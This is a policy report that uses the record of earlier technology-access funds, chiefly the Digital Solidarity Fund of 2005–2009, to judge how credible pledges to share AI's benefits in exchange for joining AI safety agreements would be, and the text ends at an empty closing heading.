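# What failed technology-access funds predict about pledges to share the benefits of AI

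## What technology-access funds and AI benefit-sharing pledges are

A technology-access fund pays for poorer countries' access to a technology. Governments have created such funds for internet connections, low-carbon energy, vaccines and substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. Rich states provide most of the money, sometimes alongside companies and foundations. Several of the funds are part of treaties, and rich countries offered the money partly to persuade poorer ones to sign.

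Proposals for artificial intelligence now copy technology-access funds. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends AI development funds under the United Nations, the World Bank and regional development banks. It cites as a precedent the Global Environment Facility, which pays for environmental projects in developing countries. The UN Secretary-General has proposed a Global Fund on AI. Nobody yet knows whether contributors would keep such promises, and the record of the older funds is the closest thing to evidence.

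### What an AI pledge can offer

AI benefit sharing means efforts to give other countries access to AI's gains. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts these efforts by whether they share the resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, or the financial proceeds.

Resources include computing power, data, trained people and knowledge of how to train a model. One way to share such resources would be a computing centre that several states pay for jointly, much as states do for the particle-physics laboratory CERN. Developers from poorer countries would apply for time on it.

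Access to finished systems requires less of the recipient, who needs an internet connection and a device but no engineers. A company could, for example, charge less for the same chatbot in poor countries. Dennis and colleagues estimate that a year of ChatGPT Plus, which cost 20 dollars a month worldwide in January 2025, came to at least a fifth of average annual income per person in low-income countries.

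The best-known design for sharing financial proceeds is the Windfall Clause, a 2019 proposal under which an AI company would promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold. Cash is the most flexible of the three offers, since a government can spend it on chips or clinics. However, shareholders would have to give up money for no obvious return.

Definitions of benefit sharing differ. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) include safety in the definition, treating efforts to stop the spread of dangerous capabilities as part of benefit sharing rather than a limit on it. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) question the term itself, because "benefits" may hide where the profits came from and "sharing" may describe dependence on a supplier. For example, a discounted chatbot and a locally owned data centre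 both count as benefit sharing, but the giver can switch off only the chatbot.

Some access to AI also comes without any pledge, so a pledge deserves credit only for what it adds to that access. The World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025) reports that more than 40 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam.

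The motives behind these offers range from development aid to export promotion, but the most important one for this report is diplomatic. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) treats shared AI resources as an incentive for states that are not at the frontier of AI to join a safety regime, meaning an international agreement that limits or supervises dangerous AI development and includes a way to check compliance.

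### Compute, and why so few have it

Compute means the chips and data-centre capacity that train and run AI systems. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) found that, among the 500 largest known AI computing clusters in 2025, 75 per cent of computing power was in the United States, 15 per cent in China and 10 per cent everywhere else. Newer estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, reported in Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026), show that roughly 72 per cent of the capacity added between 2022 and June 2026 went to the United States, 10 per cent to China and 18 per cent to all other countries. Because the first figures cover the largest clusters and the second cover added capacity, the difference between 10 and 18 per cent does not show that the rest of the world is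 catching up. The World Bank found that in June 2025 low-income countries had less than 0.1 per cent of the world's co-location capacity, which is space in data centres that many customers share.

Part of the explanation is how the chips are made. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the leading chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs them. According to the United Nations panel, a single supplier holds 80 per cent or more of the world market at each of these steps. Governments can also ban sales, as the United States has done with advanced chips for China.

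Cost also limits who can own AI compute. The World Bank cites an estimate that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent 104 billion dollars on AI data centres in 2024. Few governments could match that, and many poorer ones are already heavily indebted, as the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* points out. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute by the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

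Cheap electricity gives some developing countries only a small advantage in producing compute, according to a trade model of 85 countries in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026). Hardware makes up most of the cost of compute and sells at a world price, so production costs differ between countries by only 12 to 20 per cent. Modest problems with regulation, finance or buyers' trust can cancel an advantage of that size. These results come from a model, not from records of actual trade, but they suggest that a fund that paid only for power stations would not address the main obstacles.

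Owning compute, hosting it and using it are separate matters. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, rent most of the compute they use. A laboratory in Ghana could in principle rent time on a machine in Virginia. A compute pledge may therefore take the form of cloud credits, which are prepaid time on someone else's machines. Credits can reach users quickly because nobody has to build anything. But the supplier can also withdraw them, and the United Nations panel warns that this gives the supplier coercive power.

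### What a fund pays for, and who must pay

Technology transfer means passing equipment, know-how or the rights to use a technology from those who have them to those who do not. Equipment is the easiest to transfer, because a donor can buy a server and ship it. Know-how takes years, because people have to learn to run, repair and adapt the technology. Rights are harder still. Patents and trade secrets mostly belong to companies, so a government that promises to transfer them has to buy them, compel their owners to share them, or hope the owners do so voluntarily.

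Whether a fund has any money depends largely on whether its contributions are voluntary or assessed. A voluntary contribution is one that the payer may make or withhold. An assessed contribution is an amount that a member owes under an agreed scale. The UN's regular budget relies on assessed contributions, which depend mainly on national income. Members still pay late, and some run up large arrears, but the amount each one owes is known, whereas a government that lets a voluntary contribution lapse owes nothing.

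Non-binding targets can go unmet for decades. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to spend 0.7 per cent of national income on foreign aid. In 2023, five of 31 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, exceeded that target, according to Dennis and colleagues.

Conditionality means that one side has to meet its obligations only if the other side meets its own. A donor might release each year's money only after the recipient passes an inspection. Conditionality can also protect the recipient, as when a treaty excuses poorer members from their duties until the promised money arrives. Proposals for AI tend to put the condition on the recipient, so that countries get models or chips once they adopt safety standards.

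### One promise, from pledge to working service

Suppose a government announces at a summit that it will give 100 million dollars over five years for compute in low-income countries. The figures that follow are invented.

The announcement is a pledge, a sum that has been announced but is not yet backed by law. Some of the money may not be new. Suppose 15 million of it belongs to a research programme that the same government unveiled two years earlier. After an election, the budget tightens, and the legislature approves 70 million in total, including the old 15 million. The government signs an agreement for that amount with a development bank, which will run the programme. The 70 million is the commitment, a sum legally assigned to a purpose.

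Disbursement is the sum actually paid out. The government pays in yearly instalments and cancels the last one, so the bank receives 55 million and the government reports 55 million disbursed. The bank then has to write rules, invite applications and check applicants' accounts before it can pass the money on to recipients such as universities and hospitals. When the five years end, it has paid out 40 million and still holds the other 15 million. Both 55 million and 40 million can correctly be called "disbursed", so a disbursement figure means little unless readers know who paid whom.

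Of the 40 million dollars, 6 million goes on fees, consultants and audits, and 34 million buys cloud credits. About a third of the world's people lack reliable internet access, and in Sub-Saharan Africa only 37 per cent were online in 2023, according to figures that Dennis and colleagues collect. Some recipients have poor connections and others have nobody who has trained a model, so 14 million dollars' worth of credits expire. Recipients use the remaining 20 million dollars' worth.

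Computing power does not amount to a working service, even when people use it. The United Nations panel distinguishes access to AI from adoption, which means building AI into daily work, and holds that access alone creates no economic value. In its example from India, AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. This saved the sight of thousands because an existing care network could treat the people identified by the screening. Cloud credits would have paid for the software but not for the clinics needed to treat patients.

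The delivery rate is the share of a promised sum or good that reached recipients by a stated date, under a stated method of counting. For the invented programme, it is 70 per cent counting commitments, 55 counting the government's payments, 40 counting the bank's payments, and 20 counting computing used. An official could truthfully quote any of these figures. If a cloud company had promised credits instead, the rate would also depend on how the credits were valued, since the company might use its list price rather than what the computing costs it to supply.

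### Four tests of failure

People who call a fund a failure may mean any of four things, and each calls for its own evidence.

1. The money never came. The test compares what payers handed over with what they pledged.
2. The money came but nobody spent it. The sign is a balance that sits in the fund's account while applicants wait.
3. The fund spent the money but produced no useful access. Accounts cannot settle this; one has to know whether the equipment runs and who uses it.
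4. Access came but won no cooperation. This test applies only where the payers wanted something back, such as a signature on a treaty or obedience to its rules. It is the hardest to judge, because a country that joined might have joined anyway.

If a technology-access fund stayed empty, no recipient ever got access, so its failure is evidence about the payers and can't show whether access would have won recipients over. People can easily conclude from an empty fund that poorer countries can't be won over this way, when nobody has really tried.

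The cases can inform different tests. The Digital Solidarity Fund, which opened in Geneva in 2005, was meant to receive a voluntary one per cent of public technology contracts. Donors, development banks and universal service funds (national funds usually financed by a levy on telecom operators) have paid for telephones and internet access in places where companies saw no profit. Under the climate treaties, rich countries promised technology transfer. In 2009 they also promised to mobilise 100 billion dollars a year by 2020, and an argument followed over how to count it. Under the access and benefit-sharing rule in the biodiversity treaties, those who use another country's genetic resources, often companies, share the gains with that country. The ozone treaty's fund pays poorer countries the extra cost of giving up ozone-destroying chemicals, and it delivered far more than most. Nuclear agreements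 offer peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for a promise not to build weapons, and pandemic agreements offer vaccines in exchange for virus samples. AI is the newest case, and it is becoming possible to compare its pledges with payments.

This report includes the ozone fund and other successes because studying failures alone cannot show what causes failure. Even if every failed fund had relied on voluntary contributions, that alone would not explain the failures, because Gavi, the alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, also relies mainly on voluntary contributions and has kept going since 2000. Voluntary contributions might still contribute to failure in combination with something that Gavi lacks, but with so few funds to compare, any such conclusion will be tentative.

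## Why access is offered in return for support for AI safety rules

Some dangers of advanced AI cross borders. If someone in one country uses an AI system to design a pathogen, the disease can spread everywhere, so every government is safer when all of them regulate the most capable systems. But each may do even better if the others regulate and it leaves its own companies unregulated. Dennis and colleagues warn that countries with small AI industries may stay out of safety agreements for fear of holding those industries back. One remedy they discuss is to give access to AI's benefits only to countries that join.

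Economists are familiar with this problem from environmental treaties. Nobody can force a sovereign state to join one, and countries that don't join still benefit from the cleaner air. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) reviews models from 1993 and 1994 in which typically only two or three countries join unless they have an additional incentive. Access to a technology could provide that incentive.

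### What the proposals would exchange

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) sets out an unusually complete version of the trade. Its name recalls Atoms for Peace, the 1953 American offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its democratic allies would regulate their own frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems, and share its benefits with other members, particularly poorer ones, to compensate them for the burden of regulation. They would also use export controls to keep chips and cloud computing from states that refused the terms, so that outsiders could not build unregulated systems that would make the members' restraint pointless. O'Keefe thinks the allies have the leverage because they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain.

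*Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that the United States has strategic reasons to be generous, and cites the Marshall Plan, which helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War, as a precedent. The generosity is meant to bring states into a safety coalition and to protect the American lead, so that American developers have time to slow down and test their systems. The essay distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which shifts it. Letting a state use a model under monitoring shares benefits, but giving it the model's weights, the numbers that let anyone with enough computers run it, shares power. If the United States wanted China to halt its most advanced AI work, benefits might not be enough, because China would be left with little if the United States later broke its promise.

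*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposes putting an international body, the Frontier AI Collaborative, between giver and recipient. The Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies, inspired partly by Gavi. It would buy or develop AI systems and distribute them to people whom commercial developers serve badly. The paper also suggests, more speculatively, that membership could reward countries for joining a governance regime.

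*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only states whose AI regulation an international agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. The reward is permission to buy, so no donor has to pay for the chips. This removes one way for the promise to fail, but a country too poor to buy the chips gains little.

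Adan and colleagues base benefit sharing on redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. They also describe what recipient countries need to have in place before sharing can work.

| Proposal | Who gives what | Who receives it | Condition | What limits dangerous spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues | Leading AI states and companies: compute, model access or money | Mainly low- and middle-income countries | Participation in safety agreements | Hosted access, checks on computing jobs, possibly controls inside chips |
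| *Sharing the AI Windfall* | United States: money, monitored models, security help, advisory seats | Allies and some rivals | Safety commitments or support for the American lead | Narrow or older models, monitoring, power to cut access |
| Ho and colleagues | Public-private partnership: safe models, training, infrastructure | Member states | Stricter regulation or limits on military AI | Tight security for weights, exclusion of states likely to misuse them |
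| O'Keefe | States that gain most from AI: cheaper models, compute to run them, cash | Members, especially in the Global South | Domestic safety regulation | Export controls, expulsion |
| Belfield | Chip-exporting states: permission to import | States with certified regulation | Compliance with an international AI agency | Chip registry, random audits, features inside chips |

Most of these barriers leave control with the supplier. With hosted access, the user sends requests to a model on the supplier's computers but never holds the weights, so the supplier can filter requests, keep records and close the account. A cloud company can also check whether a customer is running an existing model on rented chips or training a potentially dangerous new one. Dennis and colleagues say chips that enforced such limits by themselves would need substantial further research. *Sharing the AI Windfall*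 adds simpler controls, such as offering models one to three generations old or slowing down the models on offer. O'Keefe worries that a country might quit the agreement and keep the compute and weights it had received, so the benefits have to strengthen recipients without helping those that defect.

Two draft treaties are much more exact about restrictions than about benefits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would oblige members to collaborate in good faith on distributing AI's benefits, but it does not specify who would pay or how much. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would ban the development of superintelligence and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Assessed contributions would fund its agency's regular budget, but help for members with beneficial uses of safe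 AI would depend on voluntary contributions. States outside the treaty could not own or run chips that might lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, so a country would join mainly to keep its chips.

### When a promise is enough

A government that is deciding whether to join can compare what it expects to receive with what it gives up. Let B be the value of the promised access and q the share of it that the government expects to arrive. Let C be the cost of accepting the rules, and O the net value of staying outside, including any offer from a rival supplier. Access persuades the country to join only if

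qB − C > O, which is the same as q > (C + O) / B.

With B = 100, C = 20 and O = 10, q must exceed 0.30. A government that expects 40 per cent of the promise to arrive gains 20 by joining and 10 by staying out, so it joins. One that expects 20 per cent gains nothing by joining, so it stays out. The invented compute programme described earlier delivered 40 per cent of its promise measured by the bank's payments, and 20 per cent measured by the computing that people used. Two governments could therefore make different decisions about the same programme if they used different measures.

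Now suppose a rival supplier offers access worth 50 with no safety rules attached, and the government expects 60 per cent of it to arrive. That adds 30 to O, raising it to 40, so q must now exceed 0.60. If O reached 80, even a promise kept in full would not be enough.

Rival offers already exist. A 2026 commentary from the Geneva Graduate Institute describes Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chips, compute and critical minerals that makes membership conditional on geopolitical alignment. In July 2026 Xi Jinping announced a Chinese-led cooperation body aimed at the Global South. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes many countries as facing a choice between proprietary American systems and Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

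A rival offer raises O only if joining means giving up that offer. Open-weight models are free to both members and non-members, so they reduce B instead. If these models already provide half of what the promise would, B falls to 50. With O back at 10, q must again exceed 0.60.

Threats have the opposite effect. A country that would lose chips it now buys by staying out might have an O of −30, and would then join even if it expected no benefits. An exclusion regime can therefore gain members without delivering anything, at least until those members find another supplier.

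The inequality does not include the safety that the rules create. A small country gets most of that safety from other countries' restraint, whether or not it joins, so safety alone may not persuade it to join. Joining does subject it to inspection, and that burden is part of C. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), each country accepts monitoring only if cooperation, minus the burden of monitoring, is worth more to it than a race without an agreement. Weak monitoring tempts countries to cheat and overly burdensome monitoring keeps them from signing, so a deal is possible only if some level of monitoring avoids both problems. Even then, both countries may keep racing, because the model shows only that cooperation can hold.

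Nobody can measure cloud credits and national sovereignty on one scale, so the numbers here are only illustrations. The history of earlier funds is more directly relevant to q than to the other three quantities, because a government has little other evidence for estimating whether a promise will be kept.

### Why the giver might not pay

Before the signing, the promise helps the giver get the rules it wants. Once recipients have passed their laws and admitted inspectors, paying gains the giver no further concessions, so it pays only if defaulting would hurt it more than paying. Suppose the remaining payments cost 60. If default brings only embarrassment, worth 15, the giver is 45 better off defaulting. If the recipient would respond by opening its data centres to unregulated developers, and the giver values that harm at 80, the giver pays.

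If a careful recipient sees in advance that the giver would lose little by defaulting, it sets q close to zero, whatever the treaty promises, and stays out. The giver then loses a deal it wanted, so it too has reason to make defaulting more damaging to itself.

*Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests several ways of making promises to share AI benefits more credible. The parties can move in small, reversible steps, so that a country pauses its AI programme without dismantling it and can restart if the other side stops paying. They can agree on penalties beforehand, or place money in escrow with a neutral party that withholds it from whoever breaks the agreement. With escrow, the giver has already handed over the money, so it saves nothing by defaulting. A record of kept promises also helps, which is a reason to make modest promises now and keep them.

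Such devices may not work forever, according to the same essay. A country with sufficiently advanced AI might become so rich and secure that nobody could punish it. If other governments merely expected this, they might refuse deals today that would benefit everyone.

Some kinds of access require the recipient to trust the supplier more than others. A cash grant is hard to take back once paid, but a supplier can cut off access to a hosted model at any time, so the recipient has to trust the supplier for as long as the agreement lasts. The barriers that keep dangerous capabilities from spreading mostly rely on this power to cut access, so the form of sharing that is safest for the supplier is often the hardest for the recipient to trust.

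The government that promises access may also be unable to provide it. *Sharing the AI Windfall* concedes that AI's gains may stay with companies such as OpenAI and Google, leaving the American government with extra tax revenue but little control over the models. A promise of model access would then depend on companies that are not parties to the treaty.

### Which recipients have leverage

How much a giver loses by failing to provide the promised access depends largely on what the recipient can do in response. A recipient has leverage if its withdrawal would noticeably weaken the safety regime, and countries differ greatly in how much their withdrawal would matter.

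China has the most bargaining power, because it could build a system as dangerous as any that the rules were meant to prevent. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and notes that a small change in that gap may alter the incentives to sign. A leader may think it can win without an agreement. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) finds that a country with an 80 per cent chance of winning the race could still gain from a treaty, under plausible assumptions about the value of victory and the risk of catastrophe. If the leader were still reluctant, the country behind could offer it concessions to join. Benefits between the two strongest powers might therefore flow to the leader, whereas a technology-access fund sends them to countries that are behind.

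The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have leverage because export controls on chips would have gaps without their cooperation. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each dual-use good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

States that host large data centres are important for verifying compliance with AI safety rules. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would track AI chips and check how they are used, which requires cooperation wherever the chips are. Such states can also use competition between suppliers to get better terms. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has urged Washington to use chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states", and a country that Washington wants to win over can ask for something in return. According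 to *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026), technologically capable middle powers may gain influence as mediators and certifiers when the great powers cannot verify each other's claims.

Large markets provide another kind of leverage. The Strategic Foresight Group's *The Essential Convergence* (2026) argues that importing states can impose safety conditions on developers that want their customers, and names Brazil and South Africa among the large emerging markets. A country with few customers has little of this leverage. *The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026) stresses how unequal AI capability is among developing countries, and gives Pacific and Caribbean island states as examples of a distinct type. If one of these states left a safety regime, the number of organisations able to train a dangerous model would probably not change.

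Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, is more hopeful about what the poorer majority can demand. He argues that no binding regime on extreme risks will win broad support unless the same bargain includes real, funded and early access. In 2024, a United Nations advisory body examined seven AI governance initiatives and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. But broad support and effective control are different goals. Belfield thinks that frontier rules can concentrate on five to ten very large companies, and the few governments that host those companies could regulate them without the agreement of those 118 countries. Stauffacher's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about legitimacy than as a claim about safety.

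That could change as training becomes cheaper. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. A country that cannot host a dangerous project today might be able to host one in a decade, and companies might move there to escape regulation. A far-sighted government would have some reason to keep giving that country access, but one under budget pressure may well prefer to wait.

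*Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that states might speed up their AI programmes to get more in return for slowing them down. Rewarding only countries with dangerous projects would encourage this, and would give nothing to countries that had never started one.

### Risk, dependence and redundancy

Critics of the bargain worry first that sharing AI spreads its dangers. More people could use capable systems to build weapons, and more developers might compete at the frontier and cut back on testing. Dennis and colleagues also cite models in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower, so a follower that would otherwise have given up decides to race. Defenders reply that the giver can choose what to share. A diagnostic tool for clinics adds little to anyone's ability to build weapons, and hosted access lets people use a model without obtaining its weights. *Beyond the Binary*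 (2026) proposes releasing weights in tiers, with more openness for models that have been shown to be safe. These replies are good for narrow applications and older models, but weaker for large amounts of compute and for frontier weights, which nobody can recall after release.

The risk of dependence is harder to answer. Once hospitals and tax offices rely on a foreign model, its supplier can threaten to withdraw it unless the government changes some unrelated policy. A country that planned around promised access and then lost it could end up worse off than if it had never been promised access. Stauffacher adds a military danger, noting that when strikes hit data centres in the Gulf in June 2026, the outages spread to banking, payments and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting.

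*Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, 2026) asks the G7 group of rich democracies for enforceable guarantees of safe and durable access to compute, data and models. Such guarantees would be hard to enforce because few bodies can penalise a G7 government. Open models offer firmer protection, because a country that has downloaded the weights keeps them whatever the provider later decides, although it still needs chips to run them. Stauffacher recommends adapting open models to local languages, farming and health care, and points to Apertus, a fully open Swiss model. Giving countries irrevocable access to safe, older models and revocable access to stronger ones would therefore reduce their dependence without giving away the most dangerous systems.

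The remaining objection is that markets will spread AI anyway. Dennis and colleagues report that users in more than 150 countries had downloaded models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times. But they also calculated in early 2025 that moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about 18 dollars a month, which was 9 per cent of monthly GDP per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Prices were falling quickly, however.

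If markets close the access gap, an aid agency can spend its money elsewhere, but a negotiator loses something to trade. An offer of access can win support only if the recipient would not have got that access otherwise, as with subsidies for users too poor to pay or long-term guarantees of scarce compute. A powerful state could also create scarcity by blocking sales it would otherwise have allowed, then offering to lift the block in exchange for a signature. Dennis and colleagues describe this as one way benefit sharing could become coercion.

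## The Digital Solidarity Fund and its voluntary one per cent

A government estimating how much of a pledge to share AI's benefits will be delivered could start with the Digital Solidarity Fund, because its backers made nearly every payment optional. The fund aimed to narrow the digital divide, the gap between rich and poor in access to information and communication technology (ICT). It launched in March 2005 and had raised about 6.4 million dollars when its secretariat closed less than four years later. Nearly all of that seems to have come from the founders' own gifts rather than from the one per cent of public contracts that they had expected to finance the fund.

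### The dispute over whether to have a fund

Abdoulaye Wade, then president of Senegal, proposed the fund in February 2003 at a preparatory meeting for the World Summit on the Information Society. The United Nations held the summit in two parts, in Geneva in December 2003 and Tunis in November 2005. The idea of "digital solidarity" goes back to a 1996 conference on technology in Africa, according to the South Centre's *The Status of the Global Digital Solidarity Fund (DSF)*.

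The early plans for the fund were large. APC, an international network of internet activists, describes one version in which consumers in North America and Europe would each have given a small voluntary sum. The women's organisation Isis International describes a UN-administered fund that would build telephone lines and other infrastructure. It also cites an estimate by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, that 1.5 million villages in developing countries had no telephone connection. Connecting them would cost 1.1 billion dollars, or 6.3 billion with internet access.

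The European Union and Japan fought every reference to the fund in the summit's texts, according to Isis International. On 9 December 2003, the day before the summit opened, the EU accepted a mention of it, but only with the word "voluntary". The Mail & Guardian's *We want an E-quality fund, women say* (2003) reported that the United States was also strongly opposed. In AFP's *Governments fail to rally around fund to bridge digital divide* (2003), Marc Furrer, the Swiss official who tried to broker an agreement, said the outcome was that the EU, Canada and Japan would study what a fund could do, and African states could go ahead without them.

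Wade went ahead within three days, setting up the fund on the last day of the summit with the mayors of Geneva and Lyon and the president of the province of Turin. They started with about one million euros from Geneva, Lyon and Senegal, according to ITU's *The Global Digital Solidarity Fund*. Senegal's communications minister promised that "No country will be forced to contribute", as the Mail & Guardian's *African project gets one million Euros at Summit* (2003) reported. The founders were now promoting the fund as voluntary, the word the EU had insisted on.

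African governments wanted a fund dedicated to ICT. The donors' main argument was that existing funds were sufficient but badly distributed, as Yoshio Utsumi, then head of the ITU, summarised it in the Mail & Guardian's *Fund to finance African ICTs is put on ice* (2003).

A UN task force then spent two months on the question. It declined to look at new mechanisms, according to ALAI's *WSIS* (2005), but listed needs that the existing ones failed to meet, such as service in remote areas, regional backbone networks and affordable broadband. Nnenna's *Digital Solidarity Report* (2005) records Amadou Top, the fund's vice-president, telling civil society groups that the task force had validated the fund by finding existing mechanisms inadequate. That overstates the finding, because the task force never asked whether a new fund would fill the gaps better than a larger aid budget would. One of its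 members, William Currie, told ALAI that Senegal and Brazil had brought no sustained arguments or data in favour of a full international fund.

France offers some evidence for the donors' side. In February 2007 its government told parliament about ADEN, a 6-million-euro programme for some sixty public internet centres in isolated parts of sub-Saharan Africa. Thirty were already operating in nine countries, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 109717*. One donor's programme was therefore about as large as the whole Digital Solidarity Fund. But sixty centres, at roughly 100,000 euros each, are very few beside 1.5 million villages. ADEN shows that donors could deliver through existing channels, but not that they were putting enough money through them. ALAI adds that without new money, internet projects would have to compete with health and clean water for the same aid.

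In February 2005 Ghana and the EU worked out a compromise under which governments would "welcome" the fund. Paragraph 28 of the Tunis Agenda, one of the summit's final documents, accordingly welcomes an "innovative financial mechanism of a voluntary nature" and adds that existing mechanisms should continue paying for new infrastructure. The UN General Assembly also welcomed the fund and encouraged voluntary contributions. In *Evolution of the Global Digital Solidarity Fund (DSF)*, Kapya and Jaston list the EU, the main bloc of developing countries and 150 further states as supporters, though this support did not commit any of them to pay.

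### One contract, step by step

The founders called their levy the Geneva Principle. It worked as follows.

1. A public body, such as a city council, decides to adopt the principle.
2. The body writes a "digital solidarity clause" into its calls for bids for ICT equipment and services, so that every bidder sees it before naming a price.
3. The winning vendor pays one per cent of the contract's value to the fund, out of its profit margin.
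4. The vendor may then use the label "Digital Solidarity".
5. The fund spends 60 per cent of the money in the least developed countries, 30 per cent in other developing countries and 10 per cent in industrialised countries and former communist economies.

The levy was voluntary only for the buyer. Once a city put the clause in a tender, whichever vendor won the contract had to pay. The fund's rules also barred spending on major infrastructure, according to UN News' *Fund for community computer projects launched in Geneva*, which excluded the telephone lines in the early plans.

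If a city buys computers and a network for 2 million euros, the vendor owes the fund 20,000 euros. A vendor that expected a profit margin of 8 per cent, or 160,000 euros, would lose an eighth of its profit to the levy. Before the fund's running costs, 12,000 euros would go to projects in the least developed countries, 6,000 to other developing countries and 2,000 to the remaining group.

However, the vendor might not bear this cost, because every bidder faces the same clause and can raise its price to compensate. A vendor that wants to keep 2 million euros after paying the levy bids 2,020,202, and the city's taxpayers cover the difference. Segond (2005), in *De la fracture numérique à la solidarité numérique*, a speech he gave in Tunis as the fund's president, insisted that the contribution was neither a tax nor a gift but an investment in future markets. If a city's suppliers passed on the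 cost, though, the contribution would have been a gift from its taxpayers.

At one per cent, raising 6.4 million dollars takes 640 million dollars of contracts, or roughly 165 million a year between the fund's launch and its closure. One large national government could have awarded that much by itself. Raising the 6.3 billion dollars the ITU thought necessary for the villages would have taken 630 billion dollars of contracts.

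### What came in and what it paid for

Actual contracts totalled far less than 640 million dollars. The ITU's account of the launch names most of the early gifts and pledges, which can be added up by converting dollars at 1.20 to the euro.

| Payer | Named gifts and pledges, in euros |
|---|---|
| Governments of Senegal, Nigeria, Algeria, Morocco, Equatorial Guinea, Kenya and Ghana | 2.5 million |
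| Geneva, Lyon, Paris, Lille, Piedmont, Rhône-Alpes and the Basque region | 2.2 million |
| French government | 0.3 million |
| Intergovernmental agency of French-speaking countries | 0.3 million |
| Total | 5.3 million |

Sandrasagra (2005), in *WSIS*, reported from Tunis that the fund had gathered 5.5 million euros (6.6 million dollars) by November 2005. The named gifts account for nearly all of it. A board member put the total at about 6 million euros in 2009, while the South Centre's estimate of 6.4 million dollars is slightly below the 2005 figure. By the board member's figure, about half a million euros came in over the last three years. Even if all of that came from the one per cent clause, it would represent only 50 million euros of contracts.

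These figures also suggest that the founders mostly paid their fixed pledges, since the fund could hardly have received 6 million euros otherwise. But the open-ended promise of one per cent produced almost nothing. In February 2005 Alain Clerc, the fund's executive secretary, told ALAI that about 120 local governments had committed to the clause. Swissinfo's *Support grows for cyber solidarity* reported backing from about 200 cities and towns. Yet the ITU lists only Geneva as applying the clause that year, and only the Swiss town of Delémont as having promised to. The ITU's list may be incomplete, but the fund's income is much more consistent with that list than with 120 active participants.

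African governments pledged nearly half of the founding money for a fund meant to bring them money from the North. Nnenna lists 18 founders in March 2005, Kapya and Jaston give 21, and Sandrasagra gives 22. Nine or ten of the founders were states. United Press International's *Laptops, funds not enough to shrink digital gap* (2005) counted nine states, with France the only one outside Africa. It also found that few people in international development had heard of the fund. Few people came when Wade and the Nigerian president, Olusegun Obasanjo, launched a public appeal for it in Tunis.

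The money did pay for some projects. According to Sandrasagra, an association in Burkina Faso used it to bring broadband to HIV/AIDS clinics, which gave patients current medical information and contact with specialists abroad. Segond told the summit that the fund was helping to rebuild the computer systems of the city government in Banda Aceh, Indonesia, after the 2004 tsunami. It was also supporting seven telemedicine and distance-learning projects in Burundi and Burkina Faso.

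The larger figures warrant more caution. APC reports that the fund showcased 111 projects in Tunis, but Segond said at the same summit that the fund was only beginning to finance its first projects. The South Centre lists later programmes for reusing second-hand computers, managing electronic waste and supplying 1,000 telemedicine units to Africa. It does not say how many units reached a clinic or how many still worked a year later.

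### The end of the fund

By late 2008 the people running the fund no longer agreed on what it was for. *Digital Solidarity Fund in risk of disappearing* (Geiger, 2009) reproduces a message about the crisis from Daniel Pimienta, who represented Latin American and Caribbean civil society on the board. According to Pimienta, the fund's new president and Wade had both stopped believing that the one per cent could work, and they wanted to move the fund to Africa and turn it into an organisation that managed projects.

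A stormy assembly in Lyon in November 2008 settled nothing. According to an online petition cited by the South Centre, the secretariat closed on 26 January 2009. The next day a second assembly, in Bamako, Mali, ordered an independent audit of the fund's strategy and finances. It put Wade in charge of arranging the audit and postponed a decision on his offer to take over the fund's management. In April Pimienta wrote that the audit had apparently not begun and that the cash was nearly gone. The fund dissolved later that year.

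### Why so little money came

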